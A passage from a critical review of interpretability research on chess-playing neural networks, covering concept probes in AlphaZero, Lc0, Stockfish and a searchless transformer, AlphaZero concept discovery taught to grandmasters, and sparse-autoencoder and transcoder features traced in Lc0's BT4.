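The Stockfish result is also relevant to the positions where AlphaZero's probe seemed to account for the capture of a queen. Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's network could recognise forks, promotions and mating attacks without search. On their reading of McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero has a similar ability because it learns moves and evaluations together, but they point out that Stockfish's network does not learn moves at all. The ability to anticipate tactics in the evaluation is therefore not evidence of an AlphaZero-like design.

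Stockfish's network is not a fully independent comparison, however, because the Lc0 dataset that supplied the positions is also on Stockfish's list of training data. Pálsson and Björnsson used Lc0 data again in 2024 to train their modified Stockfish networks. Some similarities between these networks and Lc0 may therefore come from Lc0's games.

### DeepMind's searchless transformer

Another DeepMind network, unlike AlphaZero, is a transformer with 270 million parameters that reads the position as a line of text and plays at grandmaster level without search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed it for six strategic themes: knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, kingside pawn advances, and queenside pawn advances. They used positions from the Strategic Test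 Suite, a set of 1,500 that experts have labelled by theme.

Lomasov and colleagues used three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. In the early layers, the best kind was about 80 to 85% accurate for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

In AlphaZero, only a few concepts, such as material and threats, become harder to decode in the later layers, whereas in the transformer all six themes do. Because the probes test for different things, this difference may not mean that AlphaZero's depth profile is specific to its family.

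McGrath and colleagues gave their probes every activation in a layer, for all 64 squares. Two of the three transformer probes use only the activations at the last token, which represents the move under consideration. Information about an outpost could disappear from that token but remain at the tokens for the board. The third probe uses all 79 tokens, but it first combines them using one weight per token, applied equally to all 1,024 of the token's numbers. Its accuracy was low throughout, between 57 and 67% in the main results on standard chess, so it is weak evidence that the information has gone.

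The move token may also explain the high accuracy in the early layers. If the right move in a position about pawn advances is usually a pawn advance, a probe can recognise the theme from the move. Deeper in the network, the same token has to hold an assessment of the move, and the move's identity may become harder to read. This is a conjecture, but Lomasov and colleagues don't report a probe on the input or on an untrained network, which could rule it out. They also had little data. The smallest training set in the AlphaZero study was more than 30 times the size of the whole Strategic Test Suite.

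Lomasov and colleagues then tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions than on standard ones in all 18 combinations of probe and theme, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

| Theme (sparse concept-vector probe) | Standard chess | Chess960 | Fall in points |
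|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advance of f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Advance of a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 7.6 points across all 18 combinations, less than the 10 to 20% that the abstract reports. Lomasov and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised patterns in the network. The probe could be responsible instead, since it was trained on standard positions and may have relied on regularities that Chess960 removes. This kind of probe still kept most of its above-chance accuracy on Chess960 positions.

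### What shared concepts show about AlphaZero and Lc0

Schut and colleagues note in the 2025 version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that probing has found human-like concepts in both AlphaZero and Stockfish. This finding and the searchless transformer make the success of the probes on Lc0 less informative than it first appears.

The reason is a general rule about evidence. A result E supports the claim that two networks are alike inside only to the extent that it is more probable if they are alike than if they are not:

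odds after E = odds before E × P(E | alike) / P(E | not alike)

A successful probe for check is weak evidence that a network works like AlphaZero. Nearly any strong chess network has to distinguish check from no check, since check determines which moves are legal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe would succeed on 95% of networks that work like AlphaZero and on 90% of strong chess networks that do not. A success should then raise the probability that a network works like AlphaZero from 50% to only about 51%. Much the same holds for a probe for a queen that is open to capture.

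Some of the agreement between networks can also come from the probe itself. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) probed Stockfish networks that they had trained without any positions showing a particular concept. Probe accuracy fell noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair. It stayed about the same for less important concepts, including the knight pair, even though the training data contained no examples of them. A probe can evidently construct some concepts from more basic features that a network learns for other purposes. When a probe detects the same concept in two networks, they may therefore share only those basic features.

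Still, the four studies do not establish that all chess networks contain the same concepts, because they rarely tested the same ones.

| Study | Network | Concepts | What the probes read | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero | About 200, including Stockfish's terms | Whole layers, from the input to block 20 | Most rise and level off by block 10; a few fall later |
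| Hammersborg and Strümke | Lc0's T30 | Eight yes-or-no concepts | Whole layers, all 20 blocks | Similar to AlphaZero by eye; pawn concepts stronger early |
| Pálsson and Björnsson | Stockfish 14.1 | Stockfish's terms and simpler concepts | The input and the first hidden layer | All rise |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Searchless transformer | Six strategic themes | Mostly one token, at four layers | All fall |

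The first three rows all include some form of material count, and the Lc0 and Stockfish studies both include doubled pawns and contested open files. The transformer's themes have no exact counterpart on Lc0. The broad conclusion that human concepts can be read from many chess networks is well supported. It gives some reason to expect that other human concepts found in AlphaZero will also be readable in Lc0, though this may have more to do with chess than with the two networks' common design.

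Evidence of a closer relationship between Lc0 and AlphaZero would have to come from results on which chess networks differ. King safety is a good candidate because probes predicted Stockfish's measure of it increasingly well from AlphaZero as it trained, but poorly from Stockfish's own network. If Lc0 gave the same result as AlphaZero, the agreement would be harder to explain by the fact that both play chess. If, to use invented numbers, that result had an 80% chance of appearing in a network that works like AlphaZero and a 30% chance in one that doesn't, it would raise a 50% probability that Lc0 works like AlphaZero to about 73%. Lc0 could also be tested for the late decline seen in AlphaZero's probe scores for threats and imbalance.

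The comparison would need a common procedure, because the current contrast on king safety mixes two versions of Stockfish's formula, two sets of positions and two very different depths. A researcher could compute Stockfish 8's terms for one set of human positions and train the same sparse probe on the T30 checkpoints and on Stockfish's network. They could also add the shuffled-board control that Lovering and colleagues used in Hex. The AlphaZero side of this experiment has already been published, and the rest needs only public networks and code.

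## Concepts extracted from AlphaZero without labels

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined, such as Stockfish's terms, so it would miss any concept AlphaZero computes that chess players have no name for. DeepMind's researchers therefore also searched the network's activations for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. McGrath and colleagues first used matrix factorisation. Schut and colleagues later used AlphaZero's search to pick out concepts, which they tried to teach to four grandmasters.

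### Patterns from matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation compresses the 256 numbers, none of them negative, that each block of AlphaZero's network stores for a square. It looks for a small set of "factors". Each factor is itself a list of 256 non-negative numbers, and a weighted sum of the factors should come close to what the network stores for any given square:

z_square ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

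The factors f stay the same for all squares and positions, and only the weights ω change. McGrath and colleagues fitted both on 10,000 random positions by minimising the squared error, and they allowed no negative weights. They used 36 factors for each of the 20 blocks, or 720 in all.

To interpret a factor, the researchers drew its 64 weights on the board for 50 random positions and looked for a rule that explained them. This assumes that the numbers stored for a square describe that square and its surroundings. The network's design encourages this but does not enforce it.

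Some factors can be interpreted. Two sets track the diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent. In the first block they cover only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board, so the network takes several blocks to compute where a bishop can go. McGrath and colleagues think this partly explains why their probes for threats improved gradually over the early blocks. A factor in block 3 has larger weights on squares that more of the opponent's pieces can move to, which would be useful for calculating exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

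Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that information in later blocks may no longer line up with the squares, or that some factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back through earlier blocks. They also say that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. In their PNAS article, they cite the readable factors as further evidence that the network encodes human concepts. The factors from the early blocks do support this claim for piece movement, although people chose the examples and judged them by eye.

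McGrath and colleagues also measured how single activations varied with the presence of each piece on each square in 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation aligned with e4 is associated with opposing pawns in the centre from the first block to the last. Another is associated with an opposing bishop near the centre in early blocks and with a knight on c3 that attacks e4 in late ones.

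This method can link an activation to pieces that do not affect it. One activation in the first block, also aligned with e4, varies with rooks on a1 and a8, which are too far away to affect it at that depth. It responds to an arrangement of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 that occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks are still in their corners.

### From a preferred line to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues released a preprint in 2023 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where knowledge must help with some task and a unit must leave out everything irrelevant. They assume that the network represents a concept as a direction v in activation space, with one weight for each activation in a layer.

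The method relies on the fact that AlphaZero's search prefers some lines of play to others. Whatever distinguishes the preferred line from the rejected ones may be AlphaZero's reason for choosing it. The researchers run MCTS on a position and take the line it considers best, along with a line it considers worse because of a lower evaluation or fewer visits. They then pass every position in both lines through the network and record the activations, z⁺ for the chosen line and z⁻ for the rejected one. Finally, they look for the vector v that

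minimises Σ|v_i|, such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every move t up to T

where T is the length of the line. The product v · z is the position's score on the concept. The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step, and minimising the sum of the weights keeps the vector sparse, as the penalty did for the probes. As written, a vector of zeros would meet these conditions, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

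A small invented example has three activations, two steps and a required gap of 1.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen minus rejected line, step 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chosen minus rejected line, step 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Weight in the best vector | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Activation 1 is higher by 2 in the chosen line at each step, so a weight of 0.5 on it produces the required gap (0.5 × 2 = 1). The other two activations are not needed, so their weights are zero.

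AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In that case the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. If a concept matters only to the side choosing the move, they compare every second position.

Many vectors are possible with only one rejected line, so Schut and colleagues add more rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. They stop branching five moves before the end of the chosen line so that every comparison is reasonably long. The extra comparisons should reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several ideas.

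Even so, the comparisons are far fewer than the weights. A line of ten moves with five branching points gives at most 50 inequalities, whereas a vector for AlphaZero's last body layer has 16,384 weights. Some vector will almost always satisfy 50 inequalities, whether or not AlphaZero has a matching concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply only to a single position. They report that the method finds good vectors for labelled concepts, where they can check the answer. For unlabelled concepts, the evidence has to come from the choice of positions and two filters.

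### The choice of positions

The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, since these are more likely to be complex. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. They then selected the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policy heads preferred different moves.

If the stronger version has learned something that the weaker one lacks, it should show up in positions where the two versions disagree. But they could also disagree because two moves are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues found such a case in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, where two of four training runs settled on one reply for Black and two on another, with little theoretical difference between the replies. Disagreement therefore makes it more likely that the network learned a concept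 late in training, but doesn't prove it.

### What the rank comparison shows

Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with human grandmasters' games to decide which layers to search. They passed 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in a set of activations. For example, if every position's activations were a mixture of the same three lists of numbers, the rank would be 3. They treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

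| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last layer of the body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the rank for AlphaZero's games is 412 higher than the rank for human games, a difference of about 5%. Taken at face value, this means that the sample of AlphaZero's games contains at least 412 independent directions that the human sample lacks. The human sample may also contain directions missing from AlphaZero's, because the ranks do not show how much the two sets overlap. The researchers concentrated on layers 19 and 23, where the difference was largest.

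They regard the result as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that humans lack. That conclusion goes further than the comparison, which covers only the games played. A grandmaster may fully understand a type of position but rarely reach it because human opponents avoid it.

Schut and colleagues considered whether AlphaZero's games might contain more varied positions than human games. They rejected this explanation because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. Input rank is probably too crude to settle the question. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 possible entries for a single board, or 736 after removing the 32 that pawns can never occupy. Both input ranks are close to 736, so almost any large and varied sample might give a similar result. Two samples with the same input rank can still differ in how often particular pieces appear together, and a deep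 layer responds to such combinations.

The table also has only one figure per source. Ranks for several separate samples of human games would show how much of the 5% could be due to the choice of games.

### The teachability filter

If a concept is a unit of knowledge, one player should be able to teach it to another. Schut and colleagues tested this first on networks, using the finished AlphaZero as the teacher and an earlier version from its training as the student.

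For each concept, they looked for "prototypes", positions that illustrate it. They ran MCTS on many positions and kept those in which the chosen line scored higher than a rejected line on the concept vector at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often it agreed with the teacher on the test set.

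A weak student will learn something from a strong teacher whatever positions it trains on, so other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. For the concepts that the PNAS article plots, students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, their agreement with the teacher reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The students had not seen the test positions, so they could not have memorised the answers.

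The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. Training on prototypes therefore seems to help with chess in general, which may explain some of the improvement on the concept itself. A more specific test would be to train students on the prototypes of one concept and test them on another.

The plotted students also started from an early version of AlphaZero, taken after 16,000 training steps. In the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues, Kramnik thought that a version from the same stage had only a crude grasp of material. A concept that helps such a student could therefore be one that every club player knows.

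The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The PNAS article gives this figure together with the rule for choosing the student, so it is unclear how many concepts failed for lack of a suitable student and how many because the student did not learn. The filter does not test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, which would require intervening on its activations. Schut and colleagues did amplify some concept vectors inside the network, but that experiment is more relevant to look-ahead.

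### The novelty filter

The second filter compares each remaining concept with the positions that occur in human games. From the activations for human games, the researchers calculated a set of basic directions, starting with those that account for most of the variation. They did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v as a weighted sum of the first k directions from each set:

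novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions)

For example, if the human directions left an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's left an error of 0.22, the novelty score would be 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. Using the same k for both sets matters because AlphaZero's games have the higher rank, so using all the directions would have given AlphaZero's set an advantage.

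The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teachability filter and 175 would pass both.

The novelty filter is fairly weak evidence that a concept is new to humans. The researchers extracted the concept vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games would probably reconstruct them better than directions from human games, even for a concept that humans know well. Vectors for well-known concepts could be extracted from AlphaZero's games and put through the same filter as a test. If about 73% of them also passed, passing would be little evidence of novelty.

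Schut and colleagues measured novelty numerically because they found it hard to judge in words. Any description of a new chess idea has to use existing terms such as "sacrifice" or "weakness", which makes the idea sound familiar. They also argue that a known idea can become new when it applies to an unfamiliar kind of position. If so, a concept that passes the filter might be a new use of an old idea.

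### What a concept looks like on the board

The method produces weights and example positions but no explanations, so the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. They warn that these descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. They describe one concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic goals and prevent the opponent's plans.

In one puzzle for this concept, White has to choose a ninth move. A grandmaster played 9.Be3, which develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead.

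Schut and colleagues give a continuation from AlphaZero's calculations in which Black's pawn moves to h6 and attacks the bishop, which retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6. Provoking a small weakness like this is a standard idea.

After Black castles, White makes an unusual queen sacrifice. The players first exchange pieces on d4, which leaves White's queen there. Black's knight then moves to g4, exposing the queen to attack from a bishop. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop capture the queen and then recaptures the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. White does not get the material back at once but continues to develop pieces while Black's king remains vulnerable.

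According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after the queen sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't. The same sacrifice would therefore fail after 9.Be3, even though the two positions look almost identical.

The other published puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White plays the quiet move 21.Qd2, and in AlphaZero's main line White later sacrifices a pawn with b4, which opens the position near White's own king on b1. The grandmaster called 21.Qd2 "useful" but the plan to play b4 "not natural".

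Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe both as containing a quiet move that prepares an unconventional sacrifice, but many human games also fit that description. The concept vector links the puzzles mathematically, since the chosen lines in both score higher on it than the rejected ones, but the description is too broad to show whether the puzzles share a single idea.

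The researchers compared the concept with known ones using a graph whose links reflect how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The graph links the concept to White's space and to recapturing pieces. This fits the puzzles, in which White sacrifices material and later gains space or wins back some of the material. The links help place the concept among familiar ideas but do not isolate what is new about it.

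Another concept involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In the example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king on f8, and most players would continue the attack with Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 to regroup on the queenside. Schut and colleagues say this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage, even though it eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond.

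### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts from examples alone. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two had the same set of concepts.

In phase 1, the grandmasters tried to solve the puzzles without help. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Phase 3 tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

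The preprint reports the results as percentages, whereas the PNAS article gives the number of puzzles solved.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Reported change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |
| All four (calculated) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The row for grandmaster 4 is slightly inconsistent. It reports an increase of 6 points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is an increase of about 9 points. The reported 6 points would fit 7 of 16. If the 15 should be 16, the total for phase 3 is 24 of 52, or 46%, which makes hardly any difference.

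All four players improved, and their combined success rate almost doubled. If the puzzles were independent trials, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But puzzles for the same player or concept are related, and grandmaster 1 accounts for five of the eleven additional solutions. The other three players improved from 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, and the same calculation for them gives about 14%.

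Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. On average, players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept in phase 3, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much an average would vary if one repeated the study, and 0.12 appears to be too small. Eight increases and two decreases that add up to 11 more solved puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the improvement is still distinguishable from zero, but the plausible range is about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept.

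The study had no control group, which limits it more than its size does. By phase 3, the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's solutions to at least 12 difficult puzzles, many of which broke with ordinary principles, so they may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this priming could explain part of the improvement, but they consider it less likely in players this strong, who routinely look for such moves anyway.

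The experiment with machine students gives a reason to take the problem seriously. It had a control group trained on random positions, and training on the prototypes improved play even outside the concept. A similar control for grandmasters would show some of them AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions in phase 2 and then give everyone the same test. Or the same players could also solve puzzles in phases 1 and 3 on a concept they had not studied. If they improved on those too, the gain would not be specific to the concept they had studied.

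The players also had to solve different puzzles after the lesson, because they had already seen the answers to the first set. Random allocation prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other by chance.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A grandmaster could therefore lose a point for finding an equally good alternative, or gain one by learning AlphaZero's habits without playing better chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually a sensible standard, but the results measure how well the players predict AlphaZero. Measuring improvement in their own chess would require an independent judgement of how good their moves were.

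The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept behind 9.Bg5 in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3. The player's comments suggest interest in AlphaZero's ideas, but solving two more puzzles is not enough to show that someone has learned that particular concept.

The preprint's abstract says its method shows that what such systems have learned can advance human knowledge. The PNAS article, in its remarks on sample size, treats the results only as a proof of concept. An abstract on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford calls the human study "preliminary", which fits the evidence better than the preprint's claim. The grandmasters probably became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions like these, but the claim that they learned specific concepts previously unknown to humans depends on the weaker novelty filter and on a study without controls.

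The published data allow only a limited check on the work. Schut and colleagues released all the puzzles used with the grandmasters, but not the players' individual answers or AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary. An outsider could give the puzzles to Lc0 and see how often it chooses the same moves as AlphaZero, but the two programs could choose the same move for different reasons. Comparing their concepts would require extracting directions from Lc0's activations, as later researchers have done with methods based on Schut's.

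## Features extracted from Lc0 without labels

Researchers have also searched Lc0 for concepts nobody had defined beforehand, using newer tools than the matrix factorisation applied to AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) contrasts better and worse continuations, much as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the computation of a much stronger Lc0 network and traces how it arrives at particular moves.

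### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applies the method to language models trained on chess and Othello, gives the sum as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction and b is a constant. The numbers f say how active each feature is. They are never negative, and almost all of them are zero for any given x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features.

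The 36 factors that DeepMind's researchers fitted to each AlphaZero block also add up to an approximation of the block's activations. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than there are activations, because researchers suspect that networks store more overlapping patterns than they have activations. With that many features, each can stand for one narrow pattern.

A transcoder has the same structure but predicts what one part of the network computes from the activations, instead of rebuilding the activations. Its features therefore describe a step in the computation, and researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers.

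### Poupart's contrast between better and worse lines

Poupart studied checkpoints of a ten-layer convolutional Lc0 network. It is closer in design to AlphaZero than the later transformers are, but it has half as many layers as AlphaZero.

Poupart sampled 200,000 positions for training and 20,000 for testing from the archives of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs. For each position, he generated a line that the network preferred and worse lines that left out its preferred moves. Schut and colleagues used MCTS to decide which line was better. Poupart used the network's outputs without a search, so "better" means only that the network rated the moves higher in single passes.

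Each training example joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position in one of the lines. The autoencoder has "common" features c, which should describe the shared starting position, and "differentiating" features d, which should describe what separates the lines. An extra penalty enforces this division:

Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ|d⁺ · d⁻|

The plus and minus signs mark the better and the worse line. The first sum is zero if the common features are equally active in both lines. The second is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. For example, a feature with strengths of 2 and 0 adds nothing to the second sum, while one with strengths of 2 and 1 adds 2. Poupart also trained a classifier on the differentiating features to tell better lines from worse ones.

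The finished autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time, and it rebuilds the activations with an r² of 0.81. Poupart picked two features by hand and illustrates them with boards on which they are very active. One seems to concern protection and is active on a king and a safe square for it. The other seems to mark threats by a rook. Some of the remaining features respond mainly to a single square, such as a1, or to one particular line, which looks like memorisation.

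The classifier is the most direct check of whether the features carry information about planning. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. If better and worse lines were equally frequent, random guessing would score 0.5. Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts his table, but the difference is tiny either way. The classifier apparently sees one square at a time, which makes its task harder. Even so, features designed to separate better from worse lines barely do so. Poupart did not test whether changing a feature changes the network's move, so the study is best read as an early trial of the method.

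### Features for a whole transformer

Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a newer transformer than T82, which Jenner and Cruz used to study look-ahead. BT4 has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and stores 1,024 numbers per square. Each layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP.

For the attention modules they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. An ordinary attention head moves many numbers at once from one square to another, whereas a Lorsa feature moves only one. Its activation on square i is

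z_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

where v_j is a number read from square j and A_ij is the weight of the attention from i to j. The separate terms show where the activation came from. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on h7, and 2.7 of that comes from d3, where a bishop stands. The feature is then probably carrying information about the bishop to h7.

Each layer has 16,384 transcoder features and as many Lorsa features, for a total of about 490,000 across the network. Only 30 of each type are active on a square. The training data was 800 million squares, or 12.5 million boards, from rated games on Lichess. The features explain at least 60% of the variance in each module's output, with the weakest results for attention in the middle layers. Explanations based on these features may therefore miss a substantial part of the computation.

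### Tests of what the features mean

Lin and colleagues guessed a feature's meaning from the squares where it was most active, then wrote a rule that a computer could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. They report both for 21 features, including these:

| Apparent meaning | Layer | Type | Precision | Recall |
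|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 0 | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank | 0 | Lorsa | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A mate threat by the opposing queen | 1 | Transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares that the player's knight can reach | 5 | Lorsa | 100% | 61.3% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | Transcoder | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 8 | Lorsa | 98.7% | 85.8% |
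| A square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 13 | Transcoder | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The square that the preferred move starts from | 14 | Transcoder | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| The square that the preferred move goes to | 14 | Transcoder | 99.2% | 78.7% |

Precision is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all squares satisfies the rule. Another feature is active only on squares of the same colour as the one under the player's king, so its precision is 100%. But half the board satisfies that rule, so a feature active at random would score 50%. Mate threats are rare, so a precision of 67% is much further above chance than it looks.

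Many recall figures are low. Lin and colleagues attribute this to "feature splitting", in which several narrow features each cover part of one broad human concept. That is plausible, but it also means that the descriptions are too broad. The feature for the starting square is active on fewer than one in fifty of the squares that fit its description, so it must respond to something more specific than its description.

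Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing whether each was a transcoder feature or a single MLP neuron. Scores for consistency, or how well the squares where a feature was active fitted one pattern, averaged 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for neurons. The players weren't shown the source squares for Lorsa features, which probably lowered those scores. The ratings are good evidence that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, but not that BT4 uses them as described.

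### Tracing a missed mate

To trace a move, Lin and colleagues subtract one feature's contribution from BT4's own activations, run the rest of the forward pass and record how much the move's probability changes. In the main case study, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects. They then remove each of these again to find which later features change by more than a tenth. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway.

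The case study is a position in which White's queen can give mate at once by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess in a single pass, so this failure is rare and may not show how the network typically works.

The mate depends on White's bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this drop is harder to interpret because the subtraction reverses the signal instead of just removing it. The first result is the fairer measure, and it suggests that these features contribute to the move but that BT4 also gets the information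 in other ways.

A more specific test involves Black's rook on f7. A black knight on g7 blocks the rook from defending h7, so the feature for squares covered by an opposing rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and later features that mark h7 as a target for the queen weakened or disappeared. These effects fit the feature's description, but the evidence would be stronger if copying unrelated features of similar strength to h7 had little effect.

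Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why BT4 misses the mate. Removing White's pawn from g2, far from the mating square, raises the mating move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing a feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%, so the pawn seems to affect BT4's choice mainly through that feature. The researchers argue that the pawn makes White's position look secure and biases the network towards cautious moves, but their evidence for this step is much weaker. Suppressing a later feature that tracks queen exchanges, which they consider part of the mechanism, raises the mating move's probability by only 3.6 points, compared with 62 points from removing the pawn feature.

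Other pathways cover a defence against mate, a mate in two and a knight sacrifice that a player rated above 2100 might miss. The mate-in-two pathway includes features for the rook move that gives mate on the following turn. Lin and colleagues regard this as support for Jenner's finding of look-ahead.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most probable moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move had an average overlap of 7%, or about 13 features in common. In positions where one move was far more probable than the other, the overlap was only 1.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that BT4 works out different moves largely in parallel. The 1.6% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the second move in those positions has a probability of at most 10%, and the features that most affect such a small probability could be partly noise.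 For this reason, the researchers prefer to trace moves with a probability above 25%.

### Which features appear in both networks

The table compares these results with the factors McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero and the concepts Schut and colleagues extracted from it.

| Kind of feature | AlphaZero | Lc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | Factors for diagonal moves by either side | Features for squares that a king, knight or bishop can reach |
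| Attacked squares | A factor that grows with the number of opposing pieces that can move to a square | Features for squares that an opposing rook covers |
| Captures and good moves | A factor that appears to mark good moves, such as taking an undefended queen | Features for pawn captures, queen exchanges and the destination of the preferred move |
| Threats of mate | No factor described, but probes can read a threatened mate | Several features |
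| Overall evaluation | No factor described, but probes can read Stockfish's total score | Features active across the board when a position is clearly good or bad |
| Long-term plans | Concepts such as a quiet move that prepares a sacrifice | No single feature described |

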